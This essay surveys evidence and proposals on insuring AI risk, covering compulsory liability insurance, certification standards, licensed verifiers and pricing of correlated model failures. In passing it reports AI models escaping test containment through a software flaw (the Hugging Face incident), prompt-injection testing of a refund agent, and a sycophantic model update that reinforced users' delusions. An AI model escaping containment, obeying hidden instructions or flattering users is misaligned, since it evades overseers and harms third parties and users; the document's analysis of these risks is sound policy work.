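One of the strongest studies Trout cites is about underground fuel tanks, which can leak and contaminate drinking water. Many American states ran public funds that paid for clean-ups and charged tank owners about the same however risky their tanks were. Michigan closed its fund in the 1990s, so owners there had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for old and leak-prone tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) used the change to compare leaks under the two systems over 14 years. Private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, because owners closed or replaced bad tanks before they leaked.

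The study shows that risk-based insurance did better than flat-rate insurance, but not that insurance did better than no insurance, the comparison that concerns Abraham and Schwarcz. Tanks are also unusually easy to insure well, since an insurer can learn a tank's age and construction from paperwork.

Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) came closer to comparing insurance with no insurance. They studied road deaths across the United States from 1970 to 1998, when many states were making car insurance compulsory, and used the timing of the new laws to estimate the effect of insurance itself. They estimated that road deaths rose by about 2 percent for each percentage point drop in the share of uninsured drivers. This estimate depends on the laws having affected deaths only by getting more drivers insured, but a state that started checking drivers' insurance might have changed its traffic policing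 at the same time.

Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability to each other, raised deaths by around 6 percent. But a 2010 review by the research organisation RAND found no conclusive evidence that such laws led to more accidents. Cohen and Dehejia's result on compulsory insurance is still a serious reason not to assume that a mandate will improve safety.

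Without monitoring, car insurers can see a driver's past accidents but not how the person drives. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. The volunteers were safer than average to begin with, and became about 30 percent safer while monitored. People who would refuse monitoring might respond differently, so the figure may not apply to a compulsory scheme.

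Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers, many of which could escape their debts through bankruptcy, to post bonds to cover environmental damage. The rule reached different companies at different times, so Boomhower could compare those already bound by it with those still waiting. About 6 percent of producers left the market almost immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Pollution problems then fell sharply. This is good evidence for the argument about judgment-proof companies, but a bond creates less moral hazard than insurance because the company that issues it can demand its money back from the producer. The improvement may also have come more from driving out the worst producers than from changes at those that stayed.

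The evidence on workplace injuries covers far more people but makes the insurers' role harder to isolate. Workers' compensation laws make American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and most employers must carry insurance for this. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1990 that workplace death rates would be as much as a third higher without the system, based on how deaths varied with how generous benefits were. Their estimate combines the effect of making employers liable with the effect of insurers' prices and inspections. The Cato article mentions more direct evidence that safety improved, especially at larger employers, when insurers raised premiums after claims.

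In a 2026 article, Trout credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945. The Depression, the war and new machinery changed American workplaces over the same years, so this simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of how much insurers contributed.

In anaesthesia, insurers' main contribution was their records. In the 1980s American anaesthetists began the Closed Claims Project, which collected malpractice insurers' files on finished cases. Many patients had died or suffered brain damage because nobody noticed in time that they weren't getting enough oxygen, a problem that better monitors could catch. Trout and colleagues say the project's findings helped to cause a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance easier to buy. Drugs and training also improved in the same period, so the project doesn't explain the whole fall. But it does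 show that insurers' claims files can be useful when experts are allowed to read them, which cyber insurers' lawyers have often prevented.

### When Trout expects insurers to help

Trout's 2025 article argues that these results differ because the effect of insurance depends on how careless companies would be without it and how hard insurers work to reduce losses. If a company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can't improve on that and may make it worse. Insurers can do the most good where something has already weakened a company's reasons to be careful.

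Trout separates accidents by who suffers and by how large and frequent the losses are. The table gives the article's AI examples.

| | A customer suffers | A third party suffers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small and frequent | A customer follows a chatbot's bad advice and comes to minor harm | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Rare, with losses above $100 million | A coding agent puts a bug in a client's platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

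Like Shavell, Trout thinks that customers already push companies to make products safer. Trout therefore expects insurers to add little when the harm falls on customers, unless those customers can't judge a product's safety for themselves. Trout sees the best opportunity for insurers in rare disasters that harm third parties, because a developer gets no commercial reward for preventing an accident that probably wouldn't have happened this year anyway.

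Trout justifies a mandate by pointing to the race for market share and other pressures on developers. The article also describes two pressures that involve survival. A start-up with six months of cash left has more reason to fear falling behind its rivals than having a one-in-a-thousand accident. A company so important that the government would rescue it, or would pay its victims, also has less to lose from a disaster. Insurers can't remove these pressures, but Trout expects them to impose a minimum standard of safety, because an insurer doesn't care which of its customers wins the race.

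Trout cites a survey as evidence that developers neglect catastrophes. In it, 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted more priority for AI safety research. When the question also gave biased AI decisions as an example of a safety problem, about as many experts wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout concludes that catastrophic risks are particularly neglected. A small change in wording is weak support for that conclusion, and the survey measured researchers' opinions rather than companies' behaviour.

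Insurers also have to find the effort worthwhile. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. In a new market, insurers usually prefer to sell small policies and learn about the risk from claims. They can't do that with catastrophes, since the first claim could ruin them, so they either stay out or study the danger in advance.

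Trout expects specialised insurers and mutuals to put the most effort into making their customers safer. Having only one insurer can also help, because no rival can copy its research. Trout cites a study of Swiss buildings insurance which found that monopoly insurers spent more on preventing damage. But a specialised nuclear insurer already covered the liability of Three Mile Island's operator when the reactor melted down in 1979, and Trout concedes that the sceptics have a point there.

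A single insurer could also do harm under a fault-based law. Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every developer could save money by keeping the industry's standards low, so that none of its customers looked careless. Trout gives this as another reason to prefer strict liability.

Trout concludes that insurers could make frontier AI developers considerably safer, but only against catastrophes that harm third parties, and probably only if the government designs the market carefully. The argument rests mostly on economic theory. Trout doesn't estimate the size of the benefit, and says few studies are strong enough to show what would have happened without insurance.

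The fuel tank study supports the conclusion less than Trout suggests. Trout groups tank leaks with oil spills as catastrophic risks, and contrasts them with routine pollution, where insurance has sometimes led companies to pollute more. But Yin, Kunreuther and White valued the avoided leaks at a little over $400 million in total, or about $130,000 each, far below Trout's own $100 million threshold for a catastrophe. So one of the best studies of insurers preventing harm covers a kind of accident that happened thousands of times, and it provides little evidence about unprecedented ones.

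### Which conditions AI companies meet

The clearest successes involved effective precautions that were easy to check, such as a new tank or an oxygen monitor. Experts also had plenty of past accidents to learn from. Tank owners paid more if they ignored the danger, and Texas oil producers who couldn't get a bond had to stop. Tank owners and employers had few grounds to dispute liability, although anaesthetists' patients still had to prove fault.

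| Condition | AI developers | AI deployers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A precaution that works and is easy to check | For some dangers, such as poor containment during tests | For some uses, such as limits on what an agent may buy |
| Enough accidents to learn from | Not for catastrophes | Yes for self-driving cars; elsewhere many incidents stay private |
| A policy large enough to justify an inspection | Yes for the largest developers | Rarely for small businesses |
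| Clear liability | Not yet for most harm to third parties | Clearer in some uses, such as driving |

Developers most clearly meet the condition about size. There are only a few of them, and OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million is well above the level at which insurers start to look closely at a customer, though each insurer would have less at stake if several shared the cover. The main problem is that there is no record of AI catastrophes against which to test precautions. An insurer would have to rely on experiments and expert judgement, and might require expensive safeguards that did little. Unsettled liability makes this problem worse, as Weil and Arnold warned.

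By contrast, the hardware shop's chatbot gives enough bad answers for an insurer to learn from, but the premium is only $2,000 a year, so one day of an engineer's time could cost more than the insurer expects to earn. The insurer could spread that cost by testing a popular chatbot once and using the results for every shop that rents it. Trout points out that testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply to find its weaknesses, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. The shop can't repair the model, but its insurer could offer a lower premium if the chatbot refused to answer questions about dangerous chemicals.

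Robotaxi companies probably come closest to meeting all four conditions. They run large fleets, their crashes are hard to hide, and an insurer can compare crash rates before and after a software update. They could still take less care once insured, like the drivers in Cohen and Dehejia's study, if their insurers charged every fleet the same price per mile.

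## The case for building a voluntary market first

In a CSIS paper on insurers' retreat from AI, Gregory Allen argues that insurers stay away mainly because they can't see how their customers use it. An insurer asked to cover the hardware shop's chatbot may not know which model the shop rents, whether anyone has tested it, or how often similar chatbots cause losses. Allen wants governments to help insurers get this information, hoping they will then sell much more cover without a law requiring anyone to buy it.

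If a law made developers buy large policies now, there wouldn't be enough cover available. Trout's plan needs about $2 billion of cover for each leading developer, but specialist AI policies stop at $50 million and OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million. Allen says that Bengio's call for compulsory insurance deserves serious engagement. But three of Allen's four recommendations concern information and checking, and the fourth is a government backstop that Congress would prepare now and use only if needed.

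### Who holds this view, and what they sell

The most detailed plan for a voluntary market is *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by Trout and colleagues in July 2026. Of its 37 authors, 14 work for companies that sell or arrange insurance: AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the brokers Aon and Tysers. OpenAI and Anthropic employ one author each. Only Trout takes responsibility for every claim in the paper.

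Trout and Weil, who both want compulsory insurance for leading developers, helped write the blueprint, so the two camps overlap. The blueprint mostly concerns companies that build or use AI agents on top of other companies' models. It also discusses special liability rules and government backstops for the largest catastrophes.

A different sponsor, Fathom, paid for Allen's research. Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private bodies to check AI systems, and one of Allen's recommendations is to license such bodies. Fathom also employs one of the blueprint's authors.

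Both groups argue that a lack of insurance slows the adoption of AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. AIUC estimates that insurers could add about $200 billion to American output in ten years' time. The company adjusted a forecast from the International Monetary Fund using a score for how ready the United States is for AI. The score is now 0.77, and AIUC compared a future in which it falls to 0.71 with one in which it rises to 0.79. AIUC chose both future scores, so the estimate mostly reflects its own assumptions.

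Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic. They argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow, as one did for cyber insurance. Allen replies that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature, and that even if they are right, better information could help an AI market mature years sooner.

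### A shared record of what goes wrong

In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market about AI and warned that most of their answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Allen and the blueprint both call for a shared database of AI incidents to fix this. An entry for the hardware shop's fire would give the type of system and the model behind it, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, the cause and any surviving logs. Public databases rarely record what an incident cost, so insurers would have to add figures from their own claims.

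Allen wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to offer AI companies something similar to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the American aviation regulator since 1976. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report the mistake and get some protection from punishment, and NASA removes the identifying details from the report. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports a year.

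Trout and colleagues concede that developers are unlikely to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, even if insurers press them. Supporters of voluntary insurance therefore want compulsory reporting of severe incidents. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report critical incidents. Allen wants Congress to keep such reports out of lawsuits and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. That should make companies more candid, but depending on how Congress wrote the protection, an injured person could lose some of the best evidence for their claim.

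Allen also argues that AI reports are safer to share than reports of cyberattacks, because an attacker learns nothing useful from reading, for example, that an AI invented a medical code. That is true of many incidents but not of the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them. A detailed report of that flaw could have helped a criminal before it was fixed.

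Insurers have their own reason to keep data to themselves, because an insurer that knows more than its rivals can choose better customers. Trout and colleagues think this advantage is small for AI because the technology changes so fast that data loses its value in months. But a shared database would go out of date just as quickly, so it may be more useful for spotting new kinds of accident than for setting prices. Even sceptics such as Schwarcz and Wolff want compulsory reporting, which is the best sign that the database is a good idea.

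### How a certificate leads to cover

Insurers also need a way to assess individual customers. AIUC launched AIUC-1, a technical standard for AI agents, for this purpose in 2025. It raised $15 million that year from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). The standard has more than 50 requirements in six areas. The descriptions in the table combine those from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and *AIUC-1*, a guide to the standard from the software-quality site arc42.

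| Area | What the standard looks for |
| --- | --- |
| Data and privacy | Rules for customers' data, and safeguards against leaks and unauthorised training |
| Security | Access controls, and resistance to hidden instructions and other attacks |
| Safety | Outside testing, monitoring, and human review of harmful answers |
| Reliability | Tests for hallucinations and for actions the agent had no permission to take |
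| Accountability | Logs, audit trails and human oversight |
| Society | Compliance with regulation and wider ethical norms |

Suppose the hardware shop's software supplier lets its chatbot issue refunds, which makes it an agent, and applies for a certificate. An auditor examines the company's policies and controls, perhaps including who can raise the refund limit. BSI, the British standards organisation, offers this audit, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Testers also attack the agent, for example by hiding in a customer's message an instruction to refund $5,000. The agent must reach set scores in these tests to pass.

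AIUC makes certification a condition of its insurance. Under the blueprint, the underwriter would also use the test results to set the price and terms. Testers would repeat the technical tests every three months, and the auditor would return every year. If the agent began to obey hidden instructions after an update, the company would have to fix the problem or risk a higher premium or loss of cover at renewal.

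The AI voice company ElevenLabs became a named AIUC policyholder in February 2026. Traditional insurers back its policy, which covers financial loss from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives. They disclose that some of them, including Trout, work for AIUC. The main difference shows in how the standards treat hallucinations. AIUC-1 requires outside tests and specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against source material. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention hallucinations, NIST's voluntary framework recommends safeguards, and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI has only a general rule on checking a system's output. AIUC-1 is also more burdensome than ISO 42001, and companies have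 to keep up with its quarterly revisions.

A more detailed standard doesn't necessarily prevent losses. The blueprint gives no figures comparing claims from certified and uncertified agents, and a standard launched in 2025 has had little time to produce any. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says the certificate's weight with buyers will depend on its structure, governance and acceptance in the market. AIUC-1 also has no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying model. If the shop's supplier builds on another company's model, the certificate covers what the supplier added and how the whole agent performs in tests, but not how the model's developer trained or secured it.

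The idea of making good practice a condition of cover also has support outside AIUC. OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends that insurers require a sound system of AI risk management before offering full cover, rather than excluding AI altogether.

### Agreed wording, and a view from the model provider

Insurers and customers also need to know what an AI policy means. Counting claims is one hard problem. Suppose a bad dataset causes a hardware chain's chatbot to give 400 customers the same wrong answer, and each loses $5,000. The chain's policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, both per claim. If these are 400 separate claims, each is below the deductible, so the insurer pays nothing and the chain owes the full $2 million. If they are one claim, the insurer pays $1 million. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars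 depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues want industry bodies to publish model wording that would settle such questions before a loss.

Allen also proposes a deadline for every insurer to declare whether each type of policy it sells covers AI, excludes it or doesn't mention it. As a warning about policies that don't mention AI, Allen cites a February 2026 ruling in Delaware, where a judge found that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Each state's insurance regulator currently sees only the filings in its own state. Allen wants the regulators to meet before insurers adopt exclusions for AI agents, and to map which losses American businesses can no longer insure.

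The last part of the programme would let insurers monitor a system after they have insured it. A model provider already knows which model a customer uses, whether its safety filters are on, and which actions its agent takes. An insurer given a summary of this data might notice that a chatbot sold for customer service had begun to give financial advice, and could ask about it months before the policy's renewal. Small businesses might also get cover without paying for an engineer's visit.

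Trout and colleagues base their hope that insurers will prevent losses on cyber insurers' continuous scanning of customers' systems. They cite the gap in loss ratios (the share of premiums paid out in claims) between the best and worst quartiles of large American cyber insurers, which widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. They also cite a German survey in which losses rose by about 70 percent over four years at insured businesses, compared with 250 percent in the whole economy. Both findings are consistent with careful insurers preventing losses, but a low loss ratio can also come from choosing safer customers or charging them more, and businesses that buy cyber insurance may have been better protected to begin with.

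A model provider would also have a conflict of interest when supplying evidence after an accident. In a dispute over whether the model or the shop's supplier was at fault, the provider would hold many of the records and could owe money if those records showed that the model was at fault.

### What Underwriters Laboratories shows

Supporters of private standards often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which fire insurers founded in 1894 to study the dangers of electrical equipment. UL wrote standards, tested products and put its mark on those that passed. No law required manufacturers to comply at first, but insurers and shops came to expect the mark, and building codes later required certified products.

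Trout and colleagues give the example of a device that cuts the power when damaged wiring begins to spark. UL investigated it in 1995 and published a standard in 1996, and the American electrical code required it from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Much else about houses changed in those years, so the device can't explain the whole decline, but a private standard did become law within about three years.

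Weil draws a different lesson from UL's history. Its early testers answered to insurers, who lost money if a product that passed later burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it could burn. They want a mark they can trust, so manufacturers pay for serious tests. Hugging Face, by contrast, wasn't the customer in OpenAI's test and had no way to insist on a certificate.

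The objection matters little for AIUC-1 when an insurer uses it to decide whom to cover, because that insurer still pays for mistakes. It is a bigger problem for certificates used without insurance.

### Licensed verifiers and protection from lawsuits

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and AI, developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that governments are too slow to regulate AI directly and that several private bodies should compete to find the best approach. Fathom turned his version into model legislation and calls the bodies independent verification organisations.

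Under Ball's proposal, developers would join in return for protection from liability when users misuse their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write malware that wiped the hardware shop's order book, the shop could no longer recover its losses from the developer. The protection probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI against Hugging Face, because no customer had misused the models.

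American lawmakers have tried several versions. The table describes them as CSIS and Weil do.

| Measure | Who approves the verifiers | What certification does in court | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California: SB 813 | State attorney general | Shields the developer from tort liability | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut: Public Act 26-100 | Consumer-protection department | Counts in the company's favour, without full protection | Pilot begins in July 2027 |
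| Ohio: HB 628 | State attorney general | Creates a presumption that the company isn't liable | In committee in August 2026 |
| Federal: FRONTIER Act | Federal government | No protection mentioned | Bill, introduced in July 2026 |

Connecticut's pilot is voluntary. The state will decide which harms to prevent, up to five licensed organisations will work out how to test for them, and the University of Connecticut will advise on whether to make the scheme permanent.

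Ohio's bill would go much further. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled its verifier, or hidden a serious risk it discovered later, so proving carelessness wouldn't be enough. Suppose the shop's supplier held a certificate that covered dangerous advice, then rushed out an update without testing it. The neighbour whose car burned would probably lose a claim against the supplier, and the supplier's liability insurer would owe nothing.

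The FRONTIER Act would make checks compulsory for the largest developers. An earlier draft, released in June, would have required developers that make cutting-edge models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verifier within a year and repeat the audit every six months. The verifier would have seen unredacted documents, judged whether the developer's safety plans were adequate and reported any serious weakness. Each violation could have cost up to $1 million a day.

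Weil objects that developers would choose and pay the organisations that check them, which gives those organisations a reason to be lenient.

Allen replies that rating agencies, Weil's main example of this conflict, had no supervisor, whereas a state or federal agency would license the verifiers. Allen also cites the Connecticut and Ohio measures, which bar a verifier's staff from working for, or owning shares in, the companies they check. Ohio would also cancel the legal protection if a company misled the verifier to get its certificate, and would require records to be kept for ten years. Allen thinks the real danger is in Illinois and New York, which require audits of the most advanced developers but neither license the auditors nor set rules for their independence. Verifiers would also support insurers rather than replace them, Allen says, so an insurer that relied on a certificate would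 still lose its own money if the certificate was wrong.

The rules on shares and jobs don't address Weil's main worry, which is that verifiers depend on repeat business. A verifier whose staff own no shares can still lose a client by being strict. The point about insurers is Allen's best reply, but it works only if the developer has bought insurance, which none of these measures requires. Legal protection also weakens this reply, because if a certificate defeats most claims, a liability insurer has little to lose from a bad one. Trout and colleagues themselves warn against giving companies blanket immunity in exchange for certification, because it would replace liability insurance with something cruder.

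### Would a voluntary market protect strangers?

Even if the whole programme worked and insurers could price AI developers' risks accurately, a developer could still have no financial reason to buy full cover. The developer in the earlier example has $20 billion and could cause $100 billion of harm, so most of its premium would pay for losses it could escape through bankruptcy. Weil makes this argument for compulsory cover, and nothing in the blueprint's data, standards or monitoring would change the developer's incentive.

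The developer has a reason to insure against smaller accidents. It would have to pay for $5 billion of harm in full, so it might buy that much cover if the price were fair. A voluntary market could therefore protect many third parties.

Customers can push companies to buy more than that. The hardware shop had assets of $50,000 but a policy with a $1 million limit, and real businesses often buy cover worth more than their assets. Allen notes that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who can't prove they are insured. A general liability policy bought to satisfy a customer can also pay strangers whom the company harms. Customer pressure should work on the shop's supplier, but it is weaker on the few companies that make the best models, whose customers already accept terms they would refuse from anyone else. Customers also have little reason to ask whether a developer could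 compensate strangers for an accident during testing.

Allen illustrates the power of insurance with oil shipping. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability cover, and in 2012 the United States and its allies cut Iran's exports by denying that insurance to its cargoes. A port can protect itself from an uninsured tanker because the tanker needs to dock, whereas Hugging Face had no such control over OpenAI's test.

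The nuclear industry offers some hope that companies will insure each other without being required to. After the Three Mile Island accident, American plant operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, and their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, backed it. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar mutual for AI developers. But they say the operators acted because they had discovered large uninsured losses of their own. The law already required cover for harm to the public.

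Trout and colleagues think that AI insurance policies with limits in the billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers cooperate. If they are right, insurers may by then be able to offer the $2 billion in coverage per developer that Trout wants the law to require.

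## Whether AI risk can be priced

An insurance policy needs a price that covers the claims and that a buyer will pay. Insurers can probably find such a price for a chatbot's everyday mistakes, which are fairly small and mostly unconnected. Setting one is much harder when a fault in one popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, or when a developer wants a billion dollars of cover against a kind of accident that has never happened.

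### What a premium has to pay for

An insurer's premiums have to cover the claims it expects, its expenses (such as salaries and brokers' commissions), and the cost of the capital it holds in case a year turns out badly:

premium = expected loss + expenses + (capital held × yearly cost of capital)

The last part matters because an insurer that collected only its expected loss would fail in the first bad year. Shareholders provide the money to cover losses above that amount, and they want a return for putting it at risk. If that return is 8 percent a year, every $100 million of capital adds $8 million to annual premiums.

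Suppose a developer wants to insure a $1 billion layer, the part of a loss between $500 million and $1.5 billion, and any accident that reaches the layer would use all of it. One expert puts the chance of such an accident at 0.1 percent a year and another at 5 percent. The insurer's expected annual loss is $1 million if the first expert is right and $50 million if the second is. Even 20 years without a claim wouldn't be enough to show which expert is right.

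The table adds the cost of capital, assuming that the insurer keeps enough money to pay the full $1 billion.

| Yearly chance of a claim | Expected loss | Cost of capital at 8 percent | Premium before expenses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 percent | $1 million | $80 million | $81 million |
| 1 percent | $10 million | $79 million | $89 million |
| 5 percent | $50 million | $76 million | $126 million |

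The experts' estimates differ by a factor of fifty, but the premium rises by only a little over half. This is an extreme case because the insurer sets aside separate capital for one policy. An insurer that also covers ships and hospitals can use the same capital to back many unrelated risks, which lowers the capital cost per policy and makes the disagreement matter more.

The arithmetic also helps explain why insurers quoted Trout rates of 6 to 10 percent of the limit for large AI policies. The rate in the first row is about 8 percent, for an accident expected once in a thousand years. Most of such a quote may be the cost of capital, so a high rate doesn't show that the insurer thinks an accident is likely.

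Premiums may give developers little incentive to be careful. A safeguard that cut the chance of a claim from 1 to 0.5 percent would save the developer less than $5 million on an $89 million premium. The insurer's power to refuse cover would be a stronger incentive.

Ignorance also causes adverse selection. Imagine ten developers, nine with a 0.1 percent chance of the accident and one with a 5 percent chance, and an insurer that can't tell them apart. Leaving capital aside, the insurer would have to charge each developer the average expected loss of $5.9 million, which is nearly six times the expected loss of a careful developer. If the nine careful developers decline to buy, the insurer is left with one customer, whose expected loss is $50 million. Compulsory insurance would keep all ten in the market, but the nine careful developers would subsidise the reckless one.

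### When a thousand customers fail together

Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of coverage to each of a thousand businesses that run AI agents. Each business has a 1 percent chance a year of losing the full $10 million. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million.

If failures at different businesses are unrelated, the number of claims will usually stay fairly close to ten. Regulators typically make insurers hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. Here that means enough for 19 claims, or $190 million. Premiums already provide $100 million, so the insurer needs another $90 million of capital, which costs $7.2 million. Each customer therefore pays about $107,000 before expenses.

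But if all thousand businesses rent the same model, and there is a 1 percent chance that a fault in it ruins them all, the 1-in-200 year costs $10 billion. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer now needs $9.9 billion of capital and would have to charge each customer $892,000 for the same policy. This is accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses under many policies at once.

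| How the failures are linked | 1-in-200 year | Capital needed | Total premium before expenses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | $190 million | $90 million | $107 million |
| Three separate models, each with a third of the customers | $3.3 billion | $3.2 billion | $359 million |
| One shared model | $10 billion | $9.9 billion | $892 million |

The middle row is closest to today's market, which three model providers dominate. An insurer could reduce its risk by turning away customers who use a model it is already overexposed to, but it would need to know which model each customer uses. Trout and colleagues report that nobody tracks this systematically.

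The 1-in-200 standard also doesn't require insurers to hold capital for losses with a probability below 0.5 percent. If the chance of the shared fault were 0.4 percent instead of 1 percent, an insurer could comply without holding any capital for the $10 billion loss. A cautious insurer would hold some anyway and charge for it, but might then lose customers to a less cautious one.

A fault can affect many businesses at once even while their systems keep running. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after users complained that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Every business that had built a product on the updated model could have had the same problem in the same week.

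Companies that use different model providers can still suffer losses from a common cause. Trout and colleagues point out that three cloud companies provide about 60 percent of the computing that AI agents run on. They also cite a flaw, found by researchers, that could have leaked customer data from every agent built with a popular Salesforce product. A single court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for something they had assumed was lawful. Unexpected changes in the law helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Agents from different companies might also trigger harmful behavior in each other, as trading algorithms have done in sudden stock market crashes.

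Some industry practices reduce the danger. Most companies that build AI applications keep a second provider's model ready as a backup, and providers patch known flaws quickly. A backup is very useful in an outage, but less useful if the main model is still running and giving bad advice that nobody has noticed.

Leung and colleagues explain why insurers can't treat a model failure like a hurricane. A hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses, and its wind speed gives insurers a rough guide to the damage. A faulty update has no obvious equivalent. They also call the maximum loss unbounded because the number of customers keeps growing, which seems too strong for any one insurer. The insurer can stop selling policies, and a thousand policies with $10 million limits can't produce more than $10 billion in payouts, although those limits don't cap victims' losses.

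CSIS says no insurer has credibly priced this risk yet. Trout and colleagues think accumulation is currently low, or manageable with exclusions and small limits. These views are compatible, because an insurer that excludes failures of the underlying model doesn't have to price them.

### Two tests of what is insurable

Insurers have long judged new risks against criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), written for the Geneva Association, applies nine of them to generative AI.

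| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Difficulty with generative AI | Among the three worst? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to judge without systematic testing | No |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it could survive | Bad code could cause massive disruption | Yes |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Fines and mass misinformation are expensive | Yes |
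| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate the rate | Few records, and very varied uses | No |
| Information asymmetry | To know nearly as much as the customer | Safeguards are hard to verify | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms | No |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to satisfy customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
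| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI content is harmful or biased | No |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law that allows the cover | Copyright and liability law are still changing | No |

CSIS lists loss frequency as one of the three failures, but Jia and colleagues' own summary lists average loss instead. Jia and colleagues expect that in the medium term AI losses will become frequent enough to study, and they describe the ratings as subjective and open to debate.

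Older kinds of AI meet the same criteria better. If a camera system only accepts or rejects machine parts, its owner can count its mistakes. A chatbot can say almost anything to anyone, so it can cause far more kinds of losses that an insurer doesn't expect.

Rating generative AI as a single risk produces an average loss that isn't much use to insurers, because losses vary widely between applications. Air Canada's chatbot cost it about C$812, while a faulty diagnostic tool could cost a hospital millions.

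Leung and colleagues rate each danger separately, using six criteria drawn from Berliner's longer list of criteria for insurability. Losses should be random, possible to estimate, and independent from one customer to another. The maximum loss should be bounded, the price should suit both insurer and customer, and the customer should not cause the loss on purpose. Hallucination and model drift meet all six criteria. Model bias meets some only partly, so they consider it insurable if the customer has good controls. The failure of a widely shared model doesn't meet the criteria on independence, maximum loss and price. The problem with "shadow AI", where employees use AI tools without permission, is that they do it deliberately.

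This approach is more useful to an underwriter, but the test is easier to pass. It has no separate criterion for how much less the insurer knows than its customer, which Jia and colleagues rank among the worst problems and CSIS calls the most fundamental. Leung and colleagues also treat quotes from several insurers as evidence that a danger can feasibly be priced. A quote shows that an insurer is willing to sell, but claims may still exceed premiums. There were no published figures on how claims developed over time for any of the AI products they studied, and two of the best-known sellers had been in business for less than two years.

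There are early signs of adverse selection. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people in six countries who help decide what insurance their companies buy. They found that companies that used generative AI often, or had suffered severe failures, wanted cover more than others did. But heavy users have more to insure, and an insurer that could measure their use could charge them more.

More than two-thirds of the respondents said they would pay at least 10 percent on top of their current insurance costs for AI cover. Jia and colleagues find this surprisingly high and advise caution, since survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would. For a company that spends $50,000 a year on insurance, 10 percent is $5,000. At the rates in the accumulation example, that would buy about $466,000 of cover if failures were unrelated, but only $56,000 if every customer depended on the same model.

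### Test results in place of past claims

Car insurers can estimate expected losses from millions of past crashes. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues propose estimating them from test results and other information about the system. They multiply the probable size of a loss by its probability and by how much the customer uses the system. They then adjust the result for the system's features, the customer's industry and accumulation risk, and add a profit margin.

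The national hardware chain's chatbot, for example, answers 100,000 questions a month, or 1.2 million a year. If testers ask it 10,000 realistic questions and get five dangerous answers, it would give 600 dangerous answers a year at that rate. If one in a thousand of those leads to a claim, and the average claim is $50,000, the expected loss is $30,000 a year. If one in a hundred does, the expected loss is $300,000.

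Testing can establish the 600, but not how many customers will follow the advice, get hurt and sue, and that number changed the answer tenfold. To estimate that number, the insurer needs claims data, or at least good records of incidents, which it lacked in the first place.

Tests are also poor at detecting rare failures. Even if none of the 10,000 questions had produced a dangerous answer, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03 percent, or 360 dangerous answers a year. A test of this kind won't reveal an accident that a developer would have once in a thousand years.

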